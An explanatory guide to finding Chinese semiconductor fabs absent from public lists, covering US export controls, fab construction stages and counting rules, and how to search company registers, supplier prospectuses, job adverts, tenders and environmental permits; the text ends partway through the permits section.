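# Finding unlisted chip fabs in China from satellite imagery, permits and company filings

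## What an unlisted fab is, and how a chip factory is built and started

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon. China has built many fabs over the past decade. Suppliers have always cared which fabs exist, who owns them and what they make. Governments now care too, because since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced chips and chip-making machines to Chinese buyers. Public lists of fabs are incomplete. A fab may be unlisted because its owner is obscure, its permit carries a generic name, or its backers want it overlooked. It still needs land, a registered owner, an environmental approval, a lot of electricity and water, and a very large building. Each of these leaves traces in company records, permits or satellite images, where an outside analyst can look for them.

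### The plants behind an AI chip

Inside a fab, machines build circuits on each wafer layer by layer. They deposit a thin film, project a pattern onto it with light (lithography), etch away part of the film, then clean and measure the result and start again. An advanced wafer may spend two or three months repeating these steps. A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so all of this happens in a cleanroom, a hall of constantly filtered air. Engineers rank manufacturing processes by node, a generation label in nanometres, so a 7 nm process is newer and finer than a 28 nm one. They measure a fab's capacity in wafers per month (wpm).

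Making an AI accelerator, a processor that trains and runs large AI models, requires three kinds of plant. An advanced logic fab makes the processor. A fab for DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, makes memory chips that are then stacked into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. An advanced packaging plant joins the processor and the memory stacks on a shared base with very fine wiring. Packaging plants work on finished wafers and do not count as fabs, but a shortage at any of the three kinds of plant limits accelerator production, so a survey of AI chip capacity has to cover them all.

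China can make at least the logic part. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) wrote in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a report from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, had run tens of thousands of wafers of the main processor die for Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator on roughly 7 nm and 6 nm processes.

### Unlisted, from which list and when

A fab is unlisted only relative to a particular list on a particular date. Two kinds of list matter here. The US Entity List names organisations that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods. Industry databases record individual fabs, with their capacity and node; the best known is the World Fab Forecast from the trade association SEMI. A fab can appear in SEMI's database while its owner is absent from the Entity List, and a company on the Entity List can build a fab that no database has recorded yet.

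Whether a fab is unlisted depends just as much on the date. In late October 2024, Patel and colleagues cited Pensun's new Shenzhen fab, next door to a SMIC site, as an example of a fab outside the Entity List. The US government added Pensun to the list in early December, although the building had not changed.

Most Chinese fabs outside the Entity List make ordinary chips for cars, appliances and power supplies, and their absence from the list is not suspicious. Export-control officials are interested in unlisted fabs that make advanced chips or share machines with a neighbouring fab that does.

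### How the Entity List works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, publishes the Entity List. A committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, with the Treasury where appropriate, decides who goes on it. According to BIS, adding a name takes a majority vote, while removing or changing one takes a unanimous vote. The committee can add an organisation without proof if it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" (BIS, 2024), that the organisation is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them.

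On 2 December 2024, BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) added 140 entities, with addresses in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and changed 14 existing Chinese entries. Only some of the 140 are fabs. The press release, BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), describes a mixture of fabs, toolmakers and investment companies, and toolmakers are the larger part.

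BIS marks sixteen entries, nine of them new, with Footnote 5. US licensing rules for these companies cover American chip tools, and also certain foreign-made ones if the toolmaker relied on US technology or software or the tool contains a US-origin chip. The sixteen include affiliates of SMIC, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS has amended the Entity List since December 2024, so a comparison against that version is out of date.

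### Why an unlisted company can buy what a listed one cannot

The Entity List is only one of the controls on tool sales. Some machines, such as the extreme ultraviolet lithography tools that print the finest patterns, need a licence for sale to any buyer in China. In December 2024, BIS added controls on 24 more types of equipment.

Another control, section 744.23 of the export regulations (BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*), depends on what the fab makes. A seller needs a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, even a spare part, if it knows the item will help make chips at a Chinese facility that produces "advanced-node" chips. BIS presumes it will deny the licence if the buyer's headquarters are in China. It presumes approval for a fab in China whose owner has its headquarters in the United States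 or one of a set of allied countries and has no Chinese majority shareholder.

The definition of "advanced-node" therefore decides a great deal. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) drew the lines as follows:

- logic chips at 16/14 nm or below, or with transistors of a non-planar (three-dimensional) design;
- NAND flash, the memory in phones and solid-state drives, with 128 layers or more;
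- DRAM with a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

BIS widened the DRAM test in January 2025, so the memory figures above are too lenient as a guide to the present rule.

Sellers often cannot tell what a fab makes. Under the regulation, a seller that knows a Chinese facility produces chips but does not know whether they are advanced needs a licence to supply it with chip-making equipment, materials, software or technology. This control does not cover packaging that leaves the chip's technology level unchanged, so a packaging plant can buy more freely than a logic fab.

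The table shows how the controls combine for a Chinese-owned buyer. "Ordinary tools" means chip-making machines under US jurisdiction whose type alone does not trigger a licence requirement for China.

| Buyer in China | Ordinary tools | Tools under China-wide control |
|---|---|---|
| Company on the Entity List | Licence, on the terms of its entry | Licence |
| Unlisted, and the seller knows it makes advanced chips | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence |
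| Unlisted, and the seller does not know its node | Licence | Licence |
| Unlisted, and the seller has good grounds to think it makes only older chips | No licence | Licence |

The last row matters most because many machines that work at 28 nm also work at 7 nm, so an unlisted company that presents itself as a maker of older chips can buy equipment that an advanced fab would want. Patel and colleagues argued that Chinese firms were exploiting this systematically. They described two SMIC buildings joined by a wafer bridge, an enclosed link that carries wafers between cleanrooms. One building was on the Entity List and worked on advanced logic, while the other was unlisted and could import tools for older processes. They also described unlisted companies building cleanrooms beside those of listed companies, and warned that a buyer could take delivery at a warehouse and then move the machine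 anywhere. Their evidence for the locations is good because anyone can check it in satellite imagery. They only inferred that tools or wafers passed between the buildings, and put this to the reader as a rhetorical question.

BIS closed part of this gap five weeks later. The December 2024 rule added eight "red flags", warning signs that a seller has to resolve before shipping. One covers a facility joined to an advanced fab by a bridge, tunnel or other connection. BIS treats the two buildings as one facility unless it has issued an opinion clearing the node. Others cover an older fab that orders equipment it would not need, a new customer whose senior managers overlap with those of a listed company, and a request for a machine the supplier designed for a customer now on the list. A building across the street with no physical connection does not trigger the bridge provision, though another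 red flag may apply.

As of October 2024, according to Patel and colleagues, Japan and the Netherlands had broadly matched the US controls on particular machines, but not the Entity List or the controls based on what a fab makes. So a fab that Washington had cut off could still buy some advanced Japanese or Dutch equipment.

### The 50 per cent rule, and the position in December 2026

One way around the Entity List is to set up a new company. Under the rules in force in December 2026, an unlisted, legally separate subsidiary does not inherit its parent's listing. BIS tried to change this in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, usually called the 50 per cent rule, which extends a listing to any foreign company in which listed parties together hold at least half the shares, directly or through intermediaries. The rule applied for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10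 November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Whether the rule returns then depends partly on trade diplomacy. The new date matches an extension of the US–China trade truce, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*.

Even if it were in force, the rule would leave a gap that matters for Chinese fabs, because it tests ownership and not control. Stakes of 30 and 20 per cent held by two listed companies would add up and trigger it, but a listed company could run a fab through board seats or management rights without triggering it if a city investment fund held the shares. An analyst who wants to know which fabs work for a listed company therefore needs to look beyond the shareholder register.

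BIS issued one more rule that autumn, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describe changes concerning remote access to data centres and the checks that chipmakers run on the firms whose designs they manufacture. Neither reports a change to the conditions under which a Chinese fab can buy tools.

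### From bare land to volume production

A fab project in China typically begins when a local government prepares a plot in an industrial zone and sells the right to use it. The government often also takes a stake in the company that will build there. The developer submits an environmental impact report describing the site, process, planned capacity and expected emissions. Construction then follows much the same order everywhere.

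Contractors drive piles and pour a heavy concrete base, because lithography machines tolerate almost no vibration. They then cast the cleanroom floor above it as a deep slab, which is stiff enough to damp movement and has many holes for air to flow down through. Steel trusses span the hall so that the floor needs few columns. Once the roof and walls are on, the building is a shell, a finished structure that cannot yet make anything.

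Cleanroom fit-out comes next. Crews install ceiling filters, fans and a raised floor, and lay kilometres of pipe and duct for ultrapure water, gases, chemicals, exhaust and power. Tool move-in starts when part of the cleanroom is clean enough to receive machines. Riggers lift the crated machines into the building, and engineers connect each one to its supplies and calibrate it. Tools usually cost several times as much as the building, so a company short of money or export licences can easily stall at this stage with the building's shell complete.

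The first wafers through the line are pilot wafers, which engineers use to tune the process and find defects. Customers test sample chips before they order in quantity. The fab then enters volume production, but it seldom runs at its full planned capacity even then, because companies fill a cleanroom in phases. One half may be producing chips while the other is still empty. A fab that processes any wafers counts as operating, but it produces much less in pilot production than in volume production.

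Four well-documented projects give a sense of the time involved. The dates come from the companies' own announcements and statements.

| Fab | Construction start | First tools move in | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Nanjing (logic) | July 2016 | September 2017 | First half of 2018 |
| YMTC, Wuhan (flash memory) | December 2016 | April 2018 | September 2019, for its 64-layer chips |
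| TSMC, first Arizona fab (logic) | April 2021 | December 2022 | Late 2024 |
| JASM, Kumamoto, Japan (logic) | April 2022 | October 2023 | December 2024 |

Construction took 14 to 20 months. The time from first tools to volume production varied much more, from well under a year in Nanjing to about two years in Arizona, where TSMC delayed its schedule in 2023 because it lacked workers skilled in installing equipment. Construction is therefore easier to predict than the later phase, and also easier to follow in satellite images.

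The typical Chinese project probably takes longer than these four fabs did. The companies behind them had strong backing and bought their tools before controls hindered them, or in countries the controls do not target. A Chinese fab that has to buy its tools under today's rules may wait longer for production after its shell is finished. Some projects never produce chips. GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, put up a fab building in Chengdu and closed the venture in 2020 without starting production.

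### The parts of a fab campus

The cleanroom takes up only part of the fab building. Beneath it lies the sub-fab, a floor of vacuum pumps, chemical supply units and other support equipment, and above it is a space for the fans that push filtered air downwards. Around the fab building stands the plant that keeps it running day and night:

- The central utility building houses chillers, boilers, pumps and compressors. It supplies chilled water, heat and compressed air, and cooling towers on or near it release the waste heat.
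- An electrical substation steps down power from the grid. Backup generators protect the safety systems and the most sensitive equipment, since even a brief power cut can spoil the wafers in process.
- The ultrapure water plant strips tap or river water of almost everything dissolved in it, because fabs rinse wafers many times.
- The wastewater plant treats the used water, which can carry fluoride, ammonia and metals.
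- The gas yard produces or stores nitrogen, oxygen, argon and hydrogen in bulk. Nitrogen is the largest item, and big fabs often have a plant on site that separates it from air.
- Separate stores hold chemicals and special gases, some of them toxic or liable to ignite in air, at a safe distance from the main building.
- Scrubbers clean acidic and other harmful exhaust before it leaves through the stacks.

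Offices, warehouses and sometimes dormitories fill the rest of the site. If a company has two fab buildings on a campus, a wafer bridge may link them so a wafer can start in one cleanroom and finish in the other. Several fabs can also share one central utility building, which makes it harder to tell which cleanrooms a utility plant serves.

### Who counts fabs, and why

Export-control officials need to know which facilities make advanced chips. In public comments on earlier rules, exporters asked the government to name advanced fabs, because they would rather check a list than investigate each customer. BIS cited that request as part of the background to its December 2024 listings.

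Industry bodies count fabs for commercial reasons. SEMI's members sell equipment and materials and want to know where the next orders will come from, so its database tracks construction and spending closely but has little on who is behind each company. Firms that sell screening services start with company records instead. Sayari's *Mapping China's Semiconductor Industry Using Graph Analytics and Public Data* found 8,129 Chinese companies with the word for "semiconductor" in their registered business purpose. An analyst might have to sift through that many names, but far fewer are fabs, since the word also fits designers, traders and parts suppliers.

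Journalists and legislators have mostly investigated particular networks. Patel and colleagues credit Nikkei Asia, Bloomberg and a committee of the US House of Representatives with earlier work on fabs linked to Huawei. Patel's group estimated that this network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chip-making equipment in 2024, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. SemiAnalysis sells research and the report argues for tighter controls, so the figure needs independent support.

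Researchers who estimate China's AI computing power need the most detail from a count of fabs. They multiply the wafers that advanced fabs process by the number of chips on each wafer and the share of those chips that work, then check whether there is enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging to turn them into accelerators. They need to know which buildings are running, at what node, and how many wafers a month come out, while the owner's name hardly matters.

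## Deciding what to count and finding candidates in company records

Officials who enforce export controls count companies, because the lists name companies, while researchers who estimate chip output count buildings. Two careful analysts can therefore survey the same industrial zone, report different numbers of fabs, and both be right. An analyst should write down a counting rule before searching.

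### Company, site, building or production line

The number of fabs an analyst reports depends on what counts as one fab. For example, two SMIC buildings are joined by a wafer bridge, but only one is on the Entity List. Patel and colleagues called the pair "effectively one fab" for production purposes because the bridge makes the two cleanrooms continuous. The table gives the number of fabs an analyst would have reported in October 2024 under each counting rule.

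| Unit of count | Fabs | Unlisted fabs |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate group | 1 | 0, because SMIC's parent company had its own entry |
| Registered company | 2, if each building has its own subsidiary, as the difference in listing implies | 1 |
| Site | 1 | 0 or 1, depending on how the rule treats a mixed site |
| Building | 2 | 1 |
| Production line | Unknown from outside | Unknown |

Counting companies is a poor way to count fabs. BIS normally lists legal entities, with their aliases and addresses, so a "listed building" means a building whose occupant is on the list. In December 2024 BIS added or changed twelve entries for SMIC and companies it groups with SMIC, including a holding company, a Hong Kong company and SJ Semiconductor, which packages chips. Counting each entry as a fab would give SMIC twelve fabs, a number unrelated to how many cleanrooms it has.

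To count sites, an analyst has to decide where each one ends. Patel and colleagues described Pengjin High-Tech, an unlisted start-up working on gallium nitride chips, which was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced logic. An analyst following plot boundaries would count two sites, but could count only one by treating the neighbourhood as a single site.

Counting production lines would track output most closely, but an outsider can rarely see where one line ends and another begins. One cleanroom may hold two lines for different products, and a single line may run across a bridge into a second building.

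The building is the best unit for an outside analyst to count, because it is visible in satellite images and because machines and capacity belong to a particular cleanroom. SEMI similarly tracks projects "per cleanroom facility", according to its *FABVIEW Online Data and Forecast*. For each building, the analyst should also record the registered company, the site and any physical connection to a neighbour. Someone who later estimates output can then treat two connected buildings as one production complex without changing the count.

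### Which buildings qualify

The first decision is which wafer sizes to count. Advanced logic and modern memory use 300 mm wafers, while 200 mm wafers mostly carry older types of chip. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm one, so a total that mixes the two is a poor guide to capacity. Including 200 mm also roughly doubles the number of fabs. Extracts sold from SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* cover more than 320 "fabs/lines" worldwide at 300 mm and more than 340 at 200 mm. BIS also distinguishes the two sizes in its licensing policy for SMIC's parent company. It presumes it will deny a licence, but reviews items for 200 mm production at a 200 mm facility case by case.

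Which products to count depends on the question. A survey of AI chip capacity needs logic and DRAM fabs, plus a separate table for advanced packaging plants. It can leave out flash memory, but an export-control survey has to include it because the US definition of advanced chips covers it. Analysts should wait until late in the search to exclude companies by product. If they discard gallium nitride companies at the start, they will miss Pengjin, which Patel and colleagues singled out because it could import tools that its listed neighbour would want.

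The total also depends on the stage at which a fab is counted, since a database that includes planned fabs will always have a higher total than one limited to working fabs. Many plans fail. SEMI's *Fabs Valued at Nearly $50 Billion to Start Construction in 2020* (2019) forecast 18 construction starts for 2020 and gave only ten of them a high probability. A sensible approach is to keep planned fabs on a watch list and count a building once its shell is up, noting whether it has reached tool move-in, pilot production or volume production.

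The rule also needs two dates, one for the building's state and one for the list version, because a fab such as Pensun's can change status while the building stays the same.

A usable rule for AI chips might therefore count every building in mainland China that was built to make logic chips or DRAM on 300 mm silicon wafers and had reached at least the shell stage by 30 November 2026. A fab would be unlisted if the company occupying it was not on the Entity List on that date. Buildings whose product or wafer size is unknown would remain candidates and not count toward the total.

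### Starting lists

The Entity List is free, and BIS's published reasons help sort the names on it. In December 2024 BIS added ten companies because they might contribute to Huawei's efforts to make advanced chips in China. It gave Footnote 5, which extends controls to certain foreign-made tools, only to the three chipmakers in the group: Shenzhen Pengxinxu Technology, Si'En Qingdao and SwaySure Technology. The other seven include toolmakers and optics companies. Footnote 5 can therefore help identify fabs, but it isn't limited to them, since BIS also gave it to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Microelectronics.

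English names for Chinese companies vary from source to source. For example, Patel and colleagues call Pengxinxu "Pensun". An analyst should therefore search by the Chinese name and by the 18-digit code that every registered company has.

SEMI sells its fab data in several forms, including FabView, an online service updated daily, the *World Fab Forecast*, which adds analysis and a six-quarter forecast, and *World Fab Watch*, a cheaper spreadsheet that includes research and pilot lines. Typical fields are construction start, spending, capacity, wafer size, product type and process generation. SEMI draws on published spending plans and technology roadmaps, checks them with industry contacts, and fills gaps with modelling and estimates. This works well for companies that announce their plans, but is probably weakest for a company that announces nothing and asks its suppliers to keep quiet.

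SEMI's totals also need careful reading, because its product pages date from different years and switch between the terms "fabs", "facilities" and "lines". The pages advertise over 1,000, more than 1,400 and over 1,600 entries. SEMI China's *全球集成电路制造厂商数据报告(全年订购)* (2022), for example, counted more than 133 "facilities/lines" due to start production in 2022 or later.

City-level maps help show where China's chip industry is concentrated. Stokols (2026), in *China's Chip cities*, identified five main clusters: Shenzhen and Dongguan, Shanghai's Zhangjiang district, Beijing's Yizhuang development zone, Wuhan and Hefei. He presents them as the centres of China's drive for its own chips, not as a full list of fab locations. They leave out Si'En Qingdao and all of Jiangsu province, where Sayari found over 2,700 semiconductor companies and TSMC runs its Nanjing fab.

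| Starting list | Coverage | Price for one user | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Legal entities worldwide | Free | Companies the US government has not acted on |
| FabView | Over 1,600 fabs worldwide | $8,100, or $5,450 for SEMI members | Little about owners |
| World Fab Forecast | Over 1,000 records, with forecasts | $11,100, or $7,550 for members | Little about owners |
| World Fab Watch | 1,000-plus fabs, latest quarter | $6,250, or $3,950 for members | No forecast, little about owners |
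| Stokols's map | Five clusters in China | Overview free, detail for subscribers | Fabs in other cities |

An analyst on a small budget can start with the Entity List and the free maps and spend that budget on access to company records.

### Searching the company register

Every company in mainland China, even one that has no website and gives no interviews, has an entry in the National Enterprise Credit Information Publicity System, the official register run by the State Administration for Market Regulation. Topograph's *Business registers in China* lists the main fields: name, code, registered address, legal representative, registered capital, founding date, status, business scope and shareholders.

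The search starts with business scope, the description of what a company may do. Sayari found 8,129 Chinese companies by searching for a single word, 半导体 ("semiconductor"). That is roughly five times SEMI's largest advertised total of about 1,600 fabs worldwide.

Most of the excess arises because companies tend to write their business scope broadly so that they do not have to amend it later. Even a lighting company can include the word "semiconductor", because the formal Chinese term for LED lighting is "semiconductor lighting".

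The keyword can also miss fabs, because a chipmaker may describe its business with 集成电路, "integrated circuit", and never use 半导体. A better search combines both words with the standard phrase for manufacturing chips, 集成电路芯片及产品制造, which removes most designers and traders but keeps many packaging companies. Sayari's sweep also dates from 2022 or earlier, so anyone using the method today needs to run it again.

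Registered capital is a good second filter. A 300 mm fab costs billions of dollars, so a company with capital of a few million yuan will not be building one soon. New project companies sometimes start small and raise their capital once the land and investors are in place, so the analyst should save small companies whose business scope includes manufacturing and check them again every few months.

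A company's address is another quick test, because a large fab needs its own plot. Maxone Semiconductor's listing notice, *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2025), gives the Suzhou parts maker's address as building S3 at 88 Dongchang Road in Suzhou Industrial Park. This is one building on what looks like a shared estate, which suits a maker of small components.

#### Tracing owners upwards

For each remaining company, the analyst traces the shareholders upwards until the chain ends in a person, a government body or a listed company. Chambers' *International Fraud & Asset Tracing 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, notes that this is easier in China than in some American states because Chinese companies have to disclose their shareholders. The records also cover subsidiaries and investments, and usually list former shareholders, managers and addresses going back five to ten years. For joint-stock companies,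 the register shows only the founding shareholders, but those that sell shares to the public also publish their own filings.

The 8,129 companies Sayari examined had about 35,000 direct and indirect shareholders. Sayari traced three layers of ownership and found that government bodies owned all or part of about 13 per cent of the companies, or roughly 1,050. It noted that there could be more state stakes further up, so three layers are too few for an analyst who wants to know who is behind a particular fab.

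If a listed company owns 60 per cent of a holding company that owns 50 per cent of a fab, the listed company has a 30 per cent economic interest in the fab. The suspended 50 per cent rule would still cover the fab because, as National Law Review explains, it also counts shares held by affiliates that it already covers, and the holding company is one of them. The analyst should therefore record each stake in the ownership chain as well as the multiplied percentage.

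#### People, addresses and phone numbers

Analysts can next search company databases by person to find other companies where a director or legal representative holds a post. They can also search by address, and by the phone numbers and email addresses in companies' annual reports.

These matches produce many false leads. Registration agents often put their own phone number on the records of hundreds of clients, and start-ups in the same incubator share a street address. A state investment fund may place one employee on a dozen boards. An unusual match is stronger evidence, for instance when a manager of a listed chipmaker becomes the legal representative of a new company that has just bought land next to the chipmaker.

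#### Capital increases and state funds

A large increase in registered capital often shows that a project is moving from planning to construction or tool purchases, and the names of the new shareholders help explain the increase. Chinese fabs commonly bring state funds into the project company as minority investors, and the parent company may buy them out later.

An analyst who saw only the change of shareholders at SMIC North, which runs fabs in Beijing, might mistake it for a takeover, but SMIC already held the majority. Yicai's *SMIC Gets First Regulatory Nod for Largest M&A in China's Wafer Foundry* (2026) reported that a Shanghai Stock Exchange committee had approved SMIC's plan to issue shares to five shareholders in return for their combined 49 per cent of SMIC North. The five included the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, the national chip fund. The price of about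 40.6 billion yuan implies that the whole company is worth about 83 billion yuan.

An analyst can also find candidates by listing the other holdings of a fund that has backed a known fab and looking for manufacturing companies with large capital and an industrial address. Municipal and provincial funds are especially useful, because the government that invests is often the one that supplied the land. But Sayari found local government money in hundreds of semiconductor companies, so a shared state investor is weak evidence that two companies work together.

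### Reaching the records from abroad

The official register is hard to use from outside China. According to *China-related resources*, a guide from the investigative group Bellingcat, users must supply their full legal name, a Chinese identity card number, an email address and a Chinese phone number. The site also blocks foreign VPNs. Borrowing a contact's identity number is a bad idea because it could put that person at legal risk.

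Commercial databases used to offer a way around this, but overseas users then lost access to them too. Bloomberg (2023) reported that the financial data company Wind had cut overseas users off from its company registry data, and that Qichacha and TianYanCha, two databases built on the register, had been unavailable outside mainland China for some time. Tracing ownership depends on knowing each company's shareholding structure and ultimate controller, and Reuters reported that the data missing from Wind included both.

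Access has since partly recovered, but for a fee. Shen's *Chinese corporate data provider Qichacha to launch overseas platform after Beijing approval* reported that Qichacha had passed a government security assessment for exporting data. Bellingcat's guide describes the overseas platform as a paid service, while the domestic site still requires a Chinese internet address and phone number. Some other databases show foreigners a company's name and code but require a Chinese login to see its shareholders. Know Your Customer, another vendor, says that all 120 of its automated test searches of Chinese records succeeded in the 30 days to 11 November 2026. These are the vendor's own tests of whether the service responds, and they don't measure how complete the records are.

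Local government websites carry land sales, investment announcements and environmental documents, but they may be inaccessible from outside China. Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, tested all 13,508 official Chinese government websites through home internet connections in 14 countries and found that more than half were inaccessible. About 10 per cent of the total showed deliberate and indiscriminate blocking of foreign visitors, concentrated in a limited number of provinces and cities. Brussee attributed most of the remaining failures to slow or fragmented networks.

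Given Brussee's result, an analyst who can't load a page should try again from another country and on another day before concluding that it has gone. If a city's websites are blocked, a search from abroad that finds no record of a fab is weak evidence that the city has none.

### Suppliers' prospectuses, tenders and job advertisements

According to Bellingcat's guide, anyone in any country can still read the reports of companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges without registering. An obscure fab rarely files anything there, but its suppliers may. When a supplier sells shares to the public, its prospectus has to describe its largest customers.

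MaxOne Semiconductor, the Suzhou company in building S3, makes probe cards, the devices that touch each chip on a finished wafer to test it before packaging. Its sponsor's listing letter, *上市保荐书* (2025), calls the probe card a consumable and ranks MaxOne sixth in the world in 2024. Customers reorder probe cards as they wear out, so sales to a customer give some indication of how many wafers it tests.

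Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and export-control risk, found that for three years running more than a third of MaxOne's sales had gone to one customer. The prospectus called it only "Company B" and described it as a world-renowned chip design company. Kharon concluded that Company B was probably HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, on several grounds:

- An old MaxOne job advertisement named Huawei HiSilicon among the users of its products, and another mentioned a long-term business relationship with Huawei.
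- Hubble Technology, a Huawei investment fund, bought a stake in MaxOne in 2021.
- A senior Huawei employee who had overseen global procurement joined MaxOne's board the following year.

The inference is strong, but no document names Company B, and none of the three companies answered Kharon's questions. MaxOne also depended on Company B more than its direct sales suggest, because some of its other customers, including packaging companies and chip foundries, bought its cards to test wafers for Company B, according to GMT8 Press. MaxOne's five largest customers accounted for 62 per cent of its revenue in 2022 and 81 per cent in 2024.

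The case did not uncover a fab, because Company B designs chips. MaxOne did name its second-largest customer of 2024, Shenghejing Micro, but that is the Chinese name of SJ Semiconductor, the packaging company that appears among BIS's SMIC entries, and not a foundry as Kharon describes it. To find fabs, an analyst can apply the same method to companies that sell to them directly, such as makers of chip-making tools, suppliers of industrial gas and builders of cleanrooms. The analyst then runs each customer in those companies' prospectuses through the register search.

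Chinese rules allow a company to withhold a customer's identity as a commercial or state secret, so a masked name does not prove evasion. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Kharon that fear of the Entity List was the most obvious reason for the secrecy around Huawei, but he also cited worsening relations with the United States and possible pressure from Chinese agencies. Kharon found the same pattern of Huawei investment followed by a masked main customer at five other companies.

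Sometimes other parts of a prospectus help identify a customer it doesn't name. The chip designer 3Peak described its largest customer, "Client A", as a domestic supplier of communications infrastructure. Its listed business risks included several US measures that could hurt Client A, among them the Clean Network initiative, a campaign against Chinese telecoms suppliers that had targeted Huawei. Few companies fit both the description and the risks.

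Job advertisements often reveal more than filings, because companies use them to attract staff, but they reveal less over time. In 2017 Triductor, another of Kharon's six companies, advertised for a team working on HiSilicon's chips. By 2021 its advertisement mentioned about 300 staff working inside "a leading domestic IC design company" without naming it. Triductor has also removed some online references to Huawei. Analysts should search web archives for old advertisements and save a dated copy of every new one.

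For a suspected fab, the details in job advertisements matter more than the company's claims about itself. An advertisement for lithography or etching engineers to work night shifts at a particular address suggests that a cleanroom is running or soon will be. Advertisements for construction managers suggest an earlier stage. Companies sometimes advertise jobs long before the work exists, so a single advertisement is only a lead.

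Tenders are useful because Chinese law requires public bidding for many state-funded projects. A notice for cleanroom construction, an ultrapure water system or exhaust treatment usually names the buyer and the location. A later notice names the winner, whose own announcements may mention the size of the job. Tender sites work best for finding openly state-backed projects during construction. Private buyers can invite bids without public notice, and a company trying to hide a fab has good reason to do so.

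### Legal links and control

Company records can prove that a legal link existed on a given date, but whether one company controls another is usually a judgement. Legal links and control can differ widely.

Stokols found that the Chinese register lists SiCarrier, a Shenzhen maker of chip-making equipment, as wholly owned by Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group, a city investment company. But BIS lists "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" as one of SiCarrier's aliases. Both can be accurate, since a city can own the shares while Huawei directs the work. The alias is a government's considered view, but BIS can list a company on reasonable cause and does not have to publish its evidence.

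At MaxOne, by contrast, the founder controls 50.05 per cent of the shares, including those of aligned partners, and Huawei holds 6.4 per cent through Hubble, according to Digitimes. Huawei is also very probably the main customer. It therefore has influence over MaxOne, but on these documents it would be wrong to say that Huawei owns or controls the company.

| Record | What it establishes | What it may suggest |
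|---|---|---|
| Registered shareholding | Who held the shares on that date | Control, if the stake is large and the holder acts for itself |
| Shared director | One person holds both posts | Coordination between the companies |
| Shared address or phone number | Both companies filed the same details | Common management, or the same registration agent |
| Customer in a prospectus | Sales during the stated period | Dependence on that customer |
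| Job advertisement | What the employer claimed on that date | A business relationship, or the stage of a fab |
| Alias on the Entity List | BIS links the two names | That they are one organisation |

Nominee shareholders make even the first row less reliable. A nominee holds shares in its own name on behalf of someone else, under a private contract. Chinese courts generally uphold these contracts between the parties, but the register shows only the nominee. Commercial databases that list a company's "beneficial owner" mostly calculate it from registered shareholdings, so they will show the nominee too. Since November 2024 China has required companies to report their real owners to the authorities, but the public cannot search those reports. Prospectuses are again the best open source, because a company that wants to list must disclose past nominee arrangements and unwind them.

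An analyst working from the register alone can only look for signs of a nominee. One sign is a private individual with no background in the industry who holds a large stake in a company building a fab. Another is a shareholder who pledges all their shares to a third party soon after buying them, or later sells them for a token price. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, so the analyst should note the suspicion and list the owner as unknown.

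Separate columns in the candidate file are the best way to keep fact and judgement apart. One holds the documented link, with its source and date. The other holds the analyst's view of who controls the fab and their confidence in that view. If a new shareholder or listing appears, the analyst can revise the judgement without losing the record behind it.

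## Reading construction and environmental permits

A company with the right business scope and enough capital becomes a much stronger candidate once it has land and permission to build on it. Chinese authorities publish much of the paperwork for both. One environmental file can list a fab's coordinates, wafer size, planned output and gases, sometimes years before production starts. The analyst has to find the file and judge which figures describe a working plant rather than a plan.

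### The approval chain

A developer normally files the project with local planning officials, buys or rents a site, submits an environmental impact report, and then gets building permits. The plant needs a pollutant discharge permit before it discharges anything. Once the line is running, the company tests its own pollution controls and publishes a completion acceptance report. The periods in the table are minimums or usual practice, and they vary by city.

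| Step | Who publishes it, and where | For how long | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project filing (项目备案) | Local development and reform office, through the national online platform for investment projects | No fixed limit | Project code, name, sometimes the applicant and investment |
| Land transfer (土地出让) | Local natural resources bureau, on the China Land Market website | At least 20 days before bidding opens; results usually stay searchable | Buyer, plot, price, permitted use, agreed start and completion dates |
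| Environmental impact report (环境影响报告表 or 报告书) | Local ecology bureau or development zone, on its own website | Five working days for the short form (报告表), ten for the full report (报告书), then about five more before approval | Location, buildings, process, capacity, chemicals, tools, water, emissions |
| Building permits (建设工程规划许可证, 施工许可证) | Planning and housing authorities, on local websites and a national construction platform | No fixed limit | Floor area, contract value, designer, contractor |
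| Pollutant discharge permit (排污许可证) | Ecology bureau, on the national permit platform | While valid, normally five years | Operator, emission points and limits |
| Completion acceptance (竣工环境保护验收) | The company, on its own or a consultant's website, with a summary on a national platform | At least 20 working days | What the company built, and its output during the check |

A filing records only what the developer declared, including the investment figure. Officials check the project against lists of banned and restricted industries, but they do not check whether the funding exists.

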